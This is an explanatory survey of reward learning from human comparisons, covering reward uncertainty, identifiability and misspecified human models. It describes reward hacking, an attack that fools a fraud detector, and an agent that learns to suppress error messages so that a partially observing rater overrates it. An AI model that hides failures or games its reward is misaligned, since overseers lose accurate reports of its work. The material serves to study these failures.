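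In the running example with 940 pairs, the posterior is good enough for comparing an answer with a rival when the answer is 0.5 more accurate and 0.5 longer. The reward gap has a standard deviation of 0.05, and with 95% probability the annotator's chance of choosing the answer lies between 71% and 75%. The posterior is nearly useless when the answer is 1 more accurate and 1 shorter, because the standard deviation is 1.41 and the 95% range is 6% to 94%.

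The range is more informative than the average prediction. For the second comparison, the average is 50% and the analyst doesn't know what the annotator wants. The average would also be 50% if the analyst knew that the annotator was indifferent between the two answers. A mean-field approximation makes these two cases harder to tell apart, because it would narrow the range to between 43% and 57%.

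This diagnostic also suits neural networks, whose individual weights have no meaning alone, if the analyst can approximate the posterior over their scores well enough. But the range depends on the prior, and tripling the prior's scale would widen it to almost 0% to 100%. A wide range also doesn't show whether the failure is structural or practical. The analyst can check this by cloning the data and computing the range again. With ten copies of the original pairs, the range would still be 6% to 94%, so more pairs of the same kind would not help.

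## Experiments that use reward uncertainty on language models

Nobody can compute an exact posterior over the scores of a large neural network, so researchers studying reward uncertainty in language models have to approximate one. Some compute a posterior for a small part of the network. Others train several reward models and measure how much their scores differ.

### The Alignment Auditor

Bou and colleagues built an audit around the first approach, which they call the Alignment Auditor. It tries to work out from a language model's answers which reward function the model was trained to maximise. To test it, they needed a case where they already knew the reward, so they used a toxicity classifier in place of human judges. The main experiment went as follows:

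1. They took a base language model and trained a copy of it (the expert) by reinforcement learning to get low toxicity scores.
2. Both models continued the same prompts, drawn from a public collection of about 99,000 text openings. Each continuation was about 20 tokens (word fragments) long.
3. For every prompt, they counted the expert's continuation as preferred to the base model's.
4. They turned each continuation into a list of features by averaging the language model's internal states. The features stayed fixed, and the reward was a weighted sum of them.
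5. They fitted the weights with a Bradley–Terry likelihood, a normal prior centred on zero, and a mean-field approximation of the posterior.

The labels in step 3 record which model wrote a text, not which text is less toxic. If the expert also became blander during training, and the features capture blandness, the fitted reward will favour blandness too.

Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal rounds and used the posterior from each round as the prior for the next. With Llama-3.2-1B as the language model, the log-determinant of the posterior covariance fell in every round, while accuracy and calibration improved. They then compared this procedure with a fit in a single round:

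| | Single round | Five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on pairs | 0.760 | 0.752 |
| AUC for telling toxic texts from others | 0.795 | 0.832 |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Uncertainty about single texts due to the weights | 0.127 | 0.068 |

AUC is the chance that a score ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, so an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Bou and colleagues conclude that sequential updates "effectively eliminate non-identifiability in the reward space", even though accuracy hardly differs.

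### Why five rounds gave a narrower posterior

Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the pairs arrive in one batch or five, so it can't produce this gap from the same data. The explanation therefore depends on whether both fits used the same pairs, which Bou and colleagues do not state.

If both fits used all the pairs, the gap comes from the mean-field approximation or the optimiser. The approximation is the less likely cause. With a normal likelihood, it gives each weight a precision equal to its prior precision plus a contribution from each pair, and this sum is the same whether the pairs are fitted in one batch or five. The logistic likelihood isn't exactly normal, so some difference is possible. But the optimiser ran for 3,000 steps per round, so the sequential fit had 15,000 steps in total. If the single fit stopped before it converged, its widths may still partly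 reflect their starting values.

If the single round used only a fifth of the pairs, the gap shows the effect of five times as much data. A rough calculation fits this explanation. Llama-3.2-1B's internal states have 2,048 components, so the reward presumably has 2,048 weights. If the prior variance was 1 and the pairs inform all weights equally, a log-determinant of −196 after one part of the data implies about −830 after five, which is fairly close to −897. The accuracy figures are evidence against it, because accuracy in the sequential fit rose over the rounds to 0.752. The first round alone should therefore have scored below 0.752, but the single-round fit scored 0.760.

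Neither explanation supports the claim about non-identifiability, because the log-determinant of a mean-field posterior can fall while one direction stays completely undetermined. Running the single-round fit on all the pairs for 15,000 steps would at least show whether the rounds make a difference.

The difference of 701 in the log-determinant is also less dramatic than it looks. It corresponds to a posterior volume about 10¹⁵² times smaller, but with 2,048 weights, the typical standard deviation is only 16% smaller.

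With the same prior, the reward weights for Llama-3.1-8B are typically less well determined than those for the smaller model. Bou and colleagues take the larger model's log-determinant of −1,285 after five rounds as evidence that rewards become more identifiable as models grow, but that figure depends on the number of weights. The larger model's reward has 4,096 weights, one for each component of the model's internal states. Per weight, the log-determinant is −0.31 for the larger model and −0.44 for the smaller one.

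Because the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, an auditor could have checked this more directly by applying the rank test to the feature differences before fitting anything.

### Reward variance and distance from the training data

Bou and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.989 between the variance of a text's reward and its Mahalanobis distance from the training data. Mahalanobis distance is the distance from the average training text, measured relative to the spread of the training texts in each direction. They take the correlation to confirm that the method reliably flags inputs on which the inferred reward can't be trusted.

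Much of this correlation is built into a linear model. With a mean-field posterior, the variance of a text's reward is

σ₁²x₁² + σ₂²x₂² + …

where x₁, x₂ and so on are the text's features and σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the standard deviations of their weights. The features are standardised, so the average training text has zero for every feature. Doubling a text's features doubles its distance from that average and quadruples its variance, whatever the annotators preferred. If all the weights are equally uncertain, as they are under the prior, the variance is simply proportional to the squared distance from the average text. A strong correlation could therefore appear before the model has seen a single comparison. Computing it under the prior would show how much the comparisons added.

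The running example shows that this kind of variance can understate uncertainty about the reward. With 940 pairs in which accuracy and length always differ by the same amount, the mean-field posterior gives both weights a standard deviation of 0.10. Texts with features (1, 1) and (1, −1) then both have a reward variance of 0.02. Under the exact posterior, their variances are 0.01 and 2, respectively.

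Closeness to the training texts also doesn't guarantee that the comparisons determine the reward. A data set may contain many short accurate answers and many long inaccurate ones, but to different prompts. If accuracy and length always increase together within each compared pair, the comparisons can't determine the separate weights of accuracy and length in the reward.

### What the behavioural tests show

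In another test, Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tried to detect the affected outputs. Using the toxicity classifier's score gave an AUC of 0.55 to 0.58, barely better than guessing. Using the average reward under the posterior gave 0.63 to 0.70, and using the reward's variance gave 0.86 to 0.88. These results held whether 20%, 30% or 50% of the outputs were affected.

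This result is useful to an auditor, who may not know in advance which odd inputs to look for. But the toxicity classifier is a weak baseline, since nobody designed it to detect unusual text. The Mahalanobis distance would be a stronger baseline and, given the correlation of 0.989, might do nearly as well without any reward function. The test also uses markers that are foreign to the training data. A shortcut that is common throughout the training pairs, such as length in the running example, would look ordinary.

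The most practical test trained the base model on the inferred reward. Training on the first round's reward led to reward hacking, in which a policy gets high scores from the reward model without doing what the developers want. The model avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And", but it still ended up more toxic than it did with later rewards. With the rewards from rounds two to five, it wrote fluent, on-topic continuations, and its toxicity fell about as much as when it trained on the classifier's own scores.

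So a reward inferred from too little data did harm, and one inferred from more data was good enough for this purpose. Training used only the posterior mean of the weights, not the posterior's width, so the experiment doesn't show that the width was responsible for the difference. An ordinary reward model fitted to the first fifth of the pairs, and then to more of them, might have shown the same improvement, and fitting one would be an easy control.

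The accuracy and Brier score reported for five rounds can't describe the same raw predictions. The Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) is 0.053. But the model ranks 24.8% of pairs wrongly, and in each of those pairs it gives the true winner a probability of at most one half. These pairs alone would contribute at least 0.062 to the Brier score. Bou and colleagues rescaled the probabilities before measuring calibration, which may explain the discrepancy.

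They acknowledge that a linear reward on frozen features is restrictive, that poor features can hide the structure of the task, and that a classifier is only a proxy for the truth. They also tried the method on helpfulness, again using a reward model instead of people. Accuracy on pairs was 72.5% with the smaller Llama model and 72.9% with the larger one.

### The same method applied to fraud

Swarup, Shrivastava and Thakur (2026), in *Auditing Representation-Space Fraud Detection*, adapted the Alignment Auditor to detect fake user profiles created to manipulate recommendations. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward to frozen features of real and fake profiles, with a mean-field posterior as before. When they increased the number of fake profiles in a set of film ratings from 20 to 191, the log-determinant fell from 78.49 to 15.95. Detection was already nearly perfect with 20 fake profiles (AUC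 0.999), and the AUC reached 1.000 with 191.

Swarup and colleagues call this result a sanity check, because a correctly implemented Bayesian model should become more certain as evidence accumulates. That is also the most cautious reading of the five rounds on toxicity.

With nearly ten times as many fake profiles, the average standard deviation of a weight fell from 1.86 to 1.14. It would have fallen to about 0.6 if the data had determined the weights well throughout. The near-perfect detection may explain the difference. When a weighted sum separates two groups completely, larger weights always fit better, just as unanimous choices put no upper limit on a reward gap. The prior then strongly influences the standard deviation.

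Swarup and colleagues also found an attack that the uncertainty measures failed to flag. Each fake profile copies a real user's films and ratings, then adds one to three films that the attacker wants to promote. Detection fell to chance, with an AUC between 0.48 and 0.51. The calibration error rose from 0.006 on the easiest attack to 0.374 on this one, and Swarup and colleagues describe the detector as confidently wrong.

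The model also learned a confidence parameter that multiplies the reward gap, like β in the Bradley–Terry model. It averaged 0.39 and 0.33 on the two easiest attacks and 0.55 on the attack that defeated the detector. Comparisons determine only the product of this parameter and the reward's scale, so the parameter's value depends partly on the priors and is hard to interpret as confidence.

The attack succeeds because the network that produces the frozen features uses which films a user rated and which other users rated the same films, but not the ratings themselves. A copied profile therefore gets almost the same features as its original. Swarup and colleagues prove that if real and fake profiles have the same distribution of features, no detector that uses only those features can beat chance. Calibration, Bayesian uncertainty and ensembles can't restore the information that the features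 leave out. The raw data still contained that information, and a simple count of the films each profile shares with its closest match detected the copies with an AUC of 0.92 to 0.97.

If two of a language model's answers have the same features, a reward built on those features gives them the same score and the same variance. Even if an annotator strongly prefers one answer, the posterior over the reward's weights can't represent that preference.

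### Ensembles of reward models

The most common measure of reward uncertainty is disagreement within an ensemble, which is a group of reward models trained on the same task. Before 2025, researchers mostly used ensembles to discourage reward hacking. If the members disagree about an answer, training can use a lower reward for it than their average. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback), show that the usual rules for combining scores are related. They derive the pessimistic reward

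−c log E[exp(−r/c)]

where the average E runs over the ensemble's members and a smaller c means more pessimism. As c grows, the result approaches the average score, and as c shrinks towards zero, it approaches the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2c.

The next table shows these rules applied, with c = 1, to two ensembles of ten members each. In the first, eight members give an answer a reward of 3, and the two that detect a problem with the answer give it −1. In the second, none of the ten detects the problem.

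| Rule | Two members notice | No member notices |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 2.2 | 3 |
| Lowest score | −1 | 3 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 0.8 | 3 |
| Pessimistic reward from the formula | 0.5 | 3 |

No rule helps in the second ensemble, so Hahami and colleagues say that the pessimistic reward is only as informative as the distribution used to compute it. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also poor. With five members, the typical relative error is about 71%.

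Ensemble members can also agree in a direction that the data don't determine, as the repeated fits did in the accuracy-and-length example, where they all started with both weights at zero. If each member draws its starting weights from the prior instead, fitting leaves its θ₁ − θ₂ unchanged, so that difference keeps a standard deviation of 1.41 across the ensemble, the same as in the exact posterior. Whether an ensemble reveals an undetermined direction therefore depends on whether its members started out different in that direction.

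### Comparing uncertainty methods

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles with Bayesian methods in a common framework. Some of its ensembles put several small networks on top of one pretrained language model. Two terms in the training objective affect what such an ensemble can reveal. The first pulls each small network towards its own random starting weights, which preserves disagreement where the data have no influence. The second pulls the two rewards in each pair towards a sum of zero, which sets the zero point of the reward scale, since comparisons can't determine it. Without this second term, the networks could disagree about the scores just because they used different zero points.

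*RewardUQ* compares methods that each have to give an interval for every answer's reward. A prediction about which of two answers is better counts as confident if their intervals don't overlap. Methods rank higher for confident correct predictions and lower for confident mistakes. The main finding is that the language model's size, and whether it had already been tuned for reward modelling, had the largest effect on performance. Most earlier studies started from generic pretrained models, and *RewardUQ* suggests that they could have done better with a different starting point.

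Separate reward intervals for two answers can greatly overstate the uncertainty of a comparison between them. In the running example, suppose one answer has features (1.5, −0.5) and another has features (1, −1). Under the exact posterior with 940 pairs, each reward has a standard deviation of about 1.41, because both depend on the undetermined difference θ₁ − θ₂. This difference cancels when we subtract one reward from the other, so the gap between the rewards has a standard deviation of only 0.05. The annotator's chance of choosing the first answer lies between 71% and 75%, but combining the two separate 95% intervals would give a range from 1% to nearly 100%. An ensemble can avoid this by computing the reward gap for each member and then measuring the spread of those gaps.

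*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) compares a similar range of methods on three preference data sets. The methods include Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a network and records how much its score changes, and conformal prediction, which uses errors on held-out data to set intervals that contain the true value in a chosen share of cases, here 90%. The paper measures each method's accuracy on the half of the samples about which that method is most certain. Most methods beat a random selection, but no existing method was consistently good across data sets and measures. The paper's own new method did best.

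Such tests show whether a method can tell easy predictions from hard ones. But like accuracy on held-out pairs, they can't reveal that the reward is undetermined along a direction in which the test data never vary. A conformal interval is similarly limited, because its coverage is guaranteed only for cases that resemble the held-out data.

### Separating disagreement from a lack of data

The uncertainty discussed so far comes from not knowing the reward function. People may also disagree about an answer, and more data won't make them agree. Some reward models represent this disagreement by giving each answer a distribution of rewards, with a mean r and a standard deviation s. If N(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z, then

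P(A over B) = N((r_A − r_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) prove that comparisons cannot determine the offset of the means or the overall scale in this model. Choice probabilities stay the same if we add a constant to every mean, or if we multiply all means and standard deviations by the same positive number.

They fix both with anchors, which are extra labels that say whether an answer's quality exceeds each of two fixed thresholds, t₁ and t₂. Suppose people place an answer above the lower threshold with probability N(z₁) and above the higher one with probability N(z₂). Then

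s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s·z₁

For example, let the thresholds be 0 and 1. If 97.7% of people place the answer above 0 and 84.1% place it above 1, then z₁ = 2 and z₂ = 1, so s = 1 and r = 2.

The two ambiguities in the proof are fairly harmless, since neither changes which answer has the higher mean, or which ranks higher if the analyst subtracts a multiple of s from each mean to penalise controversial answers. Comparisons can leave a more important ambiguity when each prompt has only two answers, because a single choice probability depends on s_A² + s_B² and so can't show which answer people disagree about. A reward model has to infer this from similar answers to other prompts, whereas anchors give information about each answer separately.

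Fang and colleagues tested the method on four data sets in which annotators often disagreed. Anchors weakened the strong correlation between the estimated means and standard deviations. The table shows accuracy on two benchmarks for Llama-3.2-3B reward models trained on MultiPref, one of the four data sets. The anchor labels in the last row came from the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Reward model | RewardBench | PPE-P |
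|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 71.7% | 59.3% |
| Means and variances without anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% |
| Means and variances with anchors | 80.4% | 58.2% |

The anchors helped a lot on one benchmark but not on the other, where the plain Bradley–Terry model did best. The anchored rewards also led to better policies in further tests, where a stronger reward model judged the policies in place of people. During reinforcement learning, the version without anchors soon led to reward hacking.

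It's hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from solving the identifiability problem. The anchor labels came from a strong reward model or a language model, so they also added outside knowledge about which answers are good. The main comparison doesn't include a Bradley–Terry model given the same labels.

The experiments also don't fully match the proof, which requires the anchors and the choices to reflect the same distribution of opinions. One external score determined both labels for an answer, so the labels can't show how much people disagree about that answer. The estimated s therefore partly reflects how the external score varies between similar answers. Asking several annotators whether each answer is good, acceptable or bad would match the proof more closely.

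### Priors and restrictions on the features

Another approach is to choose a prior that favours plausible rewards. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) models the reward as a sum over many factors. Each term is the factor's strength in an answer times a weight that is the same for all answers. The strengths and weights cannot be negative, and the priors favour solutions in which most of them are close to zero. Duan and colleagues expect this to suppress irrelevant factors such as length.

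They trained reward models based on the language model Gemma-2B on 40,000 comparisons. Their models were 74.2% accurate on held-out comparisons, compared with 68.8% for an ordinary Bradley–Terry model and 69.9% for an ensemble. On a benchmark subset in which the worse answer is deliberately longer and better formatted, the correlation between length and reward was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for the Bradley–Terry model. The advantage was largest with little training data. On one benchmark, their model trained on 1,000 examples matched a Bradley–Terry model trained on 20,000.

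Duan and colleagues also used the reward to train Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the trained model and the original. On average, they preferred the trained model in 51% of pairs and the original in 31%, and called the rest ties. This result is encouraging, but the sample is small.

These results show that the prior was useful on these data sets, which presumably contained some evidence against rewarding length. Without such evidence, the prior alone could not have shown that length was the irrelevant factor. In the running example, ruling out negative weights still leaves many ways to split the total of 2. A prior that favours weights near zero then makes (2, 0) and (0, 2) the two most probable splits, with equal probability. An analyst who chose one of these as the best fit would have an even chance of picking the annotator who cares only about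 length.

The factors are not fully determined either. Doubling a factor's presence in every answer and halving its weight leaves all rewards unchanged, so only the priors determine the scale of each. This matters to anyone interpreting the size of a weight.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) splits a language model's features into two parts and lets the reward depend on only one of them, instead of using posterior width. During training, a second network learns to predict the annotators' choices from the other part, while the features are adjusted to make those predictions fail. This should leave anything irrelevant to the choices in the second part, without anyone listing the irrelevant features beforehand. Yang and colleagues report less sensitivity to length and flattery. But if accuracy and length always move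 together in the compared pairs, length predicts the choices as well as accuracy does, so the training objective doesn't favor removing length from the reward.

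## What the analysis misses when the human model is wrong

Every method so far has relied on a human model, usually Bradley–Terry. If that model is wrong, feedback can uniquely determine an incorrect reward function, with a very narrow posterior.

Suppose a person wants a robot to cross an open floor to a door as quickly as possible, so every step has a reward of −1. The floor is a grid, and each step takes the robot one square closer to the door or one square further away. The person compares short clips of the robot by how far it fell short of the best it could have done, rather than by the total reward in each clip. A step towards the door has a shortfall of 0, while a step away has a shortfall of 2, because the robot wastes that step and another one coming back.

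The analyst assumes that people compare summed rewards, with β = 1, and asks the person to choose between a single step and nothing. Under the analyst's model, this question reveals the whole reward function:

| Step | True reward | Chance that the person picks the step over nothing | Reward the analyst infers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Towards the door | −1 | 50% | 0 |
| Away from the door | −1 | 12% | −2 |

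The inferred reward function is the only one that fits these choices under the analyst's model. A robot using it would still go to the door. But if the analyst used it to decide whether a reward of 20 justifies a 50-step errand, a direct walk would seem to carry no penalty, while the person would count it as a loss of 50.

The analyst would have avoided this mistake by assuming the right human model. Can behaviour reveal that model along with the reward?

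### Separating what people want from how they err

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't separate a person's reward function R from their planner p, the rule that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The analyst knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, and looks for pairs (p, R) such that p(R) = π.

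Their first theorem is that every reward function fits, given a suitable planner. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. For example, here are four explanations of someone who could have fruit for dessert but eats cake every night:

| Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Picks the better dessert |
| 0 | 1 | Picks the worse dessert |
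| 0 | 0 | Picks cake whatever the rewards are |
| 0 | 1 | Picks the better dessert unless cake is within reach |

Amin and Singh showed that an experimenter could resolve most of the ambiguity by changing the environment, but they assumed that the person acts optimally. Someone with the opposite preferences who always picks the option they like least would make the same choices as that person in every environment, so the experimenter couldn't tell them apart.

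A machine that acts on the inferred reward could perform very badly. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues (2017), which implies that for any policy the machine might follow, some reward function makes the machine's loss at least half the worst possible. Every reward function fits the person's behaviour, so the analyst can't rule that one out.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't help

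The second and third explanations of the cake seem contrived, so an analyst might hope to exclude them by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. Their argument has four steps:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour contains the policy, since running the planner on the reward function produces it. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy.
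2. Short instructions turn the policy into pairs that explain nothing. One combines a reward of zero everywhere with a planner that always outputs the policy. Another gives a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. A third reverses the sign of both parts of the second.
3. These degenerate pairs are therefore almost as simple as the simplest pair that fits.
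4. Reversing the signs in the true pair also takes only a short instruction. So a pair with exactly the opposite reward function is about as simple as the true one.

The argument depends on using a programming language in which these instructions are short. Someone could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name, but they would have to know the true pair first.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. They offer three arguments for this, though the four steps don't show it. First, a realistic planner must specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as a mistake, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgements,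 so a reasonable pair must contain choices that the policy doesn't determine. Third, people have looked for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

The conjecture matters because a simplicity prior typically halves a pair's probability for every extra bit of program. If the true pair were 100 bits longer than a degenerate one, it would start out about 10³⁰ times less probable. No observed behaviour could change that ratio, because both pairs predict the same behaviour. The reversed reward is a problem even if the conjecture is false, because its program may be a few bits longer or shorter than the true one, depending on the programming language.

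Armstrong and Mindermann also considered other measures of simplicity. Penalising slow programs doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its input, which runs about as fast as the policy. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't help either, since each degenerate pair has one trivial part. Requiring both parts to be equally complex excludes these three pairs, but other degenerate pairs could split their complexity between the two parts.

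### Assumptions that could separate them

People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about wants and mistakes that did not come from observation alone. One might be that when people calmly describe an action as a mistake, it usually was one. If the cake eater never complains about the cake, this assumption would count against the reversed pair.

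Other kinds of data don't remove the need for such assumptions. If the cake eater says "I wish I ate more fruit", that statement is another action, and a suitable planner can produce it under any reward function. The statement is evidence about the reward only if we assume that people tend to say what they want.

Another option is to examine the algorithm that produces a person's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, Bob is betting confidently, and she decides to call. She may want to win the money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems so confident. She calls in both cases, but the first algorithm estimates her chances from the cards and the second from Bob's behaviour. Someone who could read Alice's algorithm could therefore tell which reward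 she has. But they would need to know that a variable labelled "probability of winning" represents that probability, and human brains have no such labels.

Analysts can also restrict the possible biases. The theorem allows any planner, but behaviour can reveal much more within a small family of planners. Suppose someone prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. With exponential discounting, the first choice requires a daily discount factor below 0.909 and the second requires one above 0.909. With hyperbolic discounting, which divides an amount t days away by 1 + kt, any k above 0.1 explains both choices. The analyst learns something about the bias, but only by assuming its form and that a dollar is equally good whenever it arrives.

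*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describes several attempts of this kind, including models of hyperbolic discounting and of attitudes to risk. It also reports that Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the human model from data before learning the reward, and found significant practical difficulties. No human model will be completely accurate, so it matters how much error the inference can tolerate.

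### Which errors in the human model are harmless

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers an analyst who assumes one human model while the person follows another. The assumed model is robust to this error if every reward function the analyst might infer is equivalent to the true one for the purpose at hand. The paper identifies exactly which errors each standard model is robust to.

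The most encouraging result is for an analyst who assumes a Boltzmann-rational person and wants only the optimal policy. Whatever the exact pattern of the person's mistakes, the analyst will get the right policy if the person takes every action at least sometimes and, in every state, takes the best actions most often.

Suppose the person in the three-room house, whose rewards for entering the kitchen, the hall and the bedroom are 2, 1 and 0, goes to the kitchen 80% of the time and to each of the other rooms 10% of the time, however much they prefer the hall to the bedroom. With β = 1, the analyst infers that the hall and the bedroom are each worse than the kitchen by log 8 = 2.08. The true gaps are 1 and 2, so the analyst gets both wrong and mistakenly rates the hall and the bedroom as equally good, but still correctly identifies the kitchen as the best choice.

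This tolerance doesn't extend to systematic mistakes. If the cake eater would be better off with fruit but eats cake most nights, the condition fails. If the analyst wants to rank all policies correctly instead of just finding the best, the only harmless error is a wrong value of β. Under a model in which the person always acts optimally, no error is harmless, even if the analyst only wants to find the best policy.

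The most discouraging result concerns errors about the environment. A human model includes the transition probabilities that guide the person's decisions. Recall the robot that carries a tray and spills the drinks 20% of the time. Suppose a person chooses between carrying the tray and leaving it, which has a reward of 0, and their choices show that carrying it has an expected reward of 4. The analyst mistakenly believes that the chance of a spill is 21%. All three reward functions below then fit the person's choices perfectly:

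| Reward for arriving | Reward for spilling | Expected reward with a 21% chance of spilling | Expected reward with the true 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −75 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| −101 | 399 | 4 | −1 |

A robot that uses the last reward function and knows the true chance of a spill would leave the tray, although the person would want it carried. The theorem covers every human model that S′-redistribution leaves unchanged, including the three standard ones for demonstrations. The error in the reward ranges from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies the same way, to 1. However small the error in the transition probabilities is, the analyst can't guarantee that the error in the reward is below 0.5. If the discount factor is wrong, the analyst also can't guarantee finding the optimal policy, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

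These are worst-case results. An analyst who knows that spilling drinks is bad can discard the last row, and the first row overestimates the value of carrying the tray by only 1. The paper also cites simulations by Chan and colleagues (2021), in which wrong human models caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models improved.

### Raters who see only part of what happened

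Raters may also be mistaken about what they are judging. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) studies raters who see only part of what an AI system did. Each rater forms a belief about what probably happened and compares expected returns under that belief, with Bradley–Terry noise in the comparisons.

In one of their examples, an agent can install software or skip the installation, and the rater sees only the log. The numbers here are invented for illustration. The installation succeeds half of the time. Success has a reward of 6, failure −8, and skipping 0. The agent can also suppress error messages, which lowers the reward by 1 whether the installation succeeds or fails. The log looks the same after any successful installation. It is empty if the agent skips the installation or if the installation fails and the agent hides the errors.

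Suppose a rater who sees a success thinks it equally likely that the agent was or wasn't suppressing errors. A trusting rater believes that 10% of empty logs hide a failure, while a suspicious rater believes that 90% do.

| What the agent does | True expected reward | As the trusting rater sees it | As the suspicious rater sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips the installation | 0 | −0.9 | −8.1 |
| Installs and shows errors | −1 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
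| Installs and hides errors | −2 | 2.3 | −1.3 |

Standard training assumes that the rater saw everything, so it rewards whatever looks best. With the trusting rater, the agent learns to hide errors, which is actually its worst option. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, because the agent looks better to the rater by making the rater overestimate it more. With the suspicious rater, the agent installs the software openly when it should not install it. They call this overjustification, because the agent accepts a worse result to avoid being underestimated.

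Suppose that what happened fully determines what the rater sees, and that training produces a policy that looks best to the rater but isn't truly best. They prove that this policy must show at least one of these failures when compared with a truly optimal policy that doesn't look best to the rater.

### What changes when the analyst models the rater's beliefs

An analyst who knows the rater's beliefs can correct for them to some extent. In the example, the analyst can learn three numbers from choices between logs, up to a common constant: the average of the rewards for open and hidden success, the reward for an open failure, and a weighted average of the rewards for skipping and for a hidden failure. These three numbers don't determine the five unknown rewards. The true rewards for open and hidden success are 6 and 5, but rewards of 1 and 10 also average 5.5 and produce the same choices.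 With those rewards, installing with hidden errors has an expected reward of 0.5 and becomes the best option. Even a perfect model of the rater therefore doesn't rule out a reward function that favours deception.

The general result uses a matrix B with a row for each thing the rater might see and a column for each possible course of events. Each entry is the probability the rater gives to that course of events after seeing the evidence. If G lists the true returns, the choices depend only on BG. Two return functions therefore produce the same choices exactly when their difference is a constant plus some vector v that satisfies two conditions:

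- Bv = 0, so the rater's expectations stay the same.
- Some reward function has v as its returns.

Lang and colleagues call the set of such vectors the ambiguity. If it contains only zero, the choices determine all returns up to a constant. Otherwise, even unlimited data may not determine the optimal policy. This makes the ambiguity more serious than shaping, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged.

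The second condition can remove ambiguity that the rater's limited view would otherwise cause. Suppose an agent does two jobs, and the rater sees only a log showing that one failed, but not which. If the return is an undiscounted sum, and a failure has the same reward whichever job it affects, both cases have the same return, so not knowing which job failed leaves no ambiguity about the return.

Lang and colleagues tested the correction with simulated raters in four cases where standard training led to the wrong policy. Modelling the rater's beliefs led to the optimal policy in three of them. In the fourth, the agent still hid errors because of the remaining ambiguity. Some ambiguity also remained in one of the three successful cases, and the researchers attribute that success to luck.

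Nobody knows a real rater's beliefs exactly. If the ambiguity contains only zero, small errors in the modelled beliefs B cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But the error bound grows as B gets closer to having a nonzero ambiguity, much as a small singular value makes a weight hard to estimate. Lang and colleagues doubt that people form beliefs about everything that may have happened in a complex environment. They suggest modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them.

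*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) considers the opposite case, in which the learning system sees only part of the situation. The system estimates the hidden state with an imperfect model of the environment, then fits a Bradley–Terry reward to those estimates. The bound on the reward's error has one term that shrinks as people make more comparisons and another that depends on the accuracy of the environment model. More comparisons don't reduce the second term.

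Their guarantee requires a system that quickly forgets its past, so that errors in the estimated state don't build up. Let κ_P be the smallest overlap between the next-state probabilities from any two states after the same action, and κ_Φ the corresponding overlap for observations. The condition is

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1

With overlaps of 0.8 and 0.5, the left side is 0.5, and the accumulated error is at most twice the bound for a single step. If κ_P falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the left side is 1.25 and the guarantee no longer holds. Zolnouri and Cayci assume the Bradley–Terry model, so their result doesn't reduce the ambiguity that arises when raters see too little.

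### Do people judge summed reward or regret?

The person watching the robot at the start of this section judged each clip by its regret, the shortfall from the best possible decisions. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* proposed this human model as an alternative to summed reward. The regret of a stretch of behaviour is the sum of its advantages with the sign reversed, and the chance of choosing one stretch over another is

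P(A over B) = σ(regret(B) − regret(A))

The summed-reward and regret models disagree when a clip ends before the consequences of its actions occur. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it by the end. In another, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The summed-reward model ranks the first clip higher because nothing bad has happened yet, while the regret model ranks the second higher because the driver did the best thing possible.

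The paper proves that if people choose by regret, unlimited comparisons of all stretches of a given length determine which policies are optimal. Optimal stretches have zero regret and all others have more, so the stretches that people rank highest show which actions are best. The proof doesn't require noise or a known discount factor.

Choices based on summed reward lack this guarantee when a task can end at different times and people compare equally long stretches of it, because those comparisons can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward. They also lack it when people compare single steps and the analyst doesn't know the discount factor, which has no effect on those choices.

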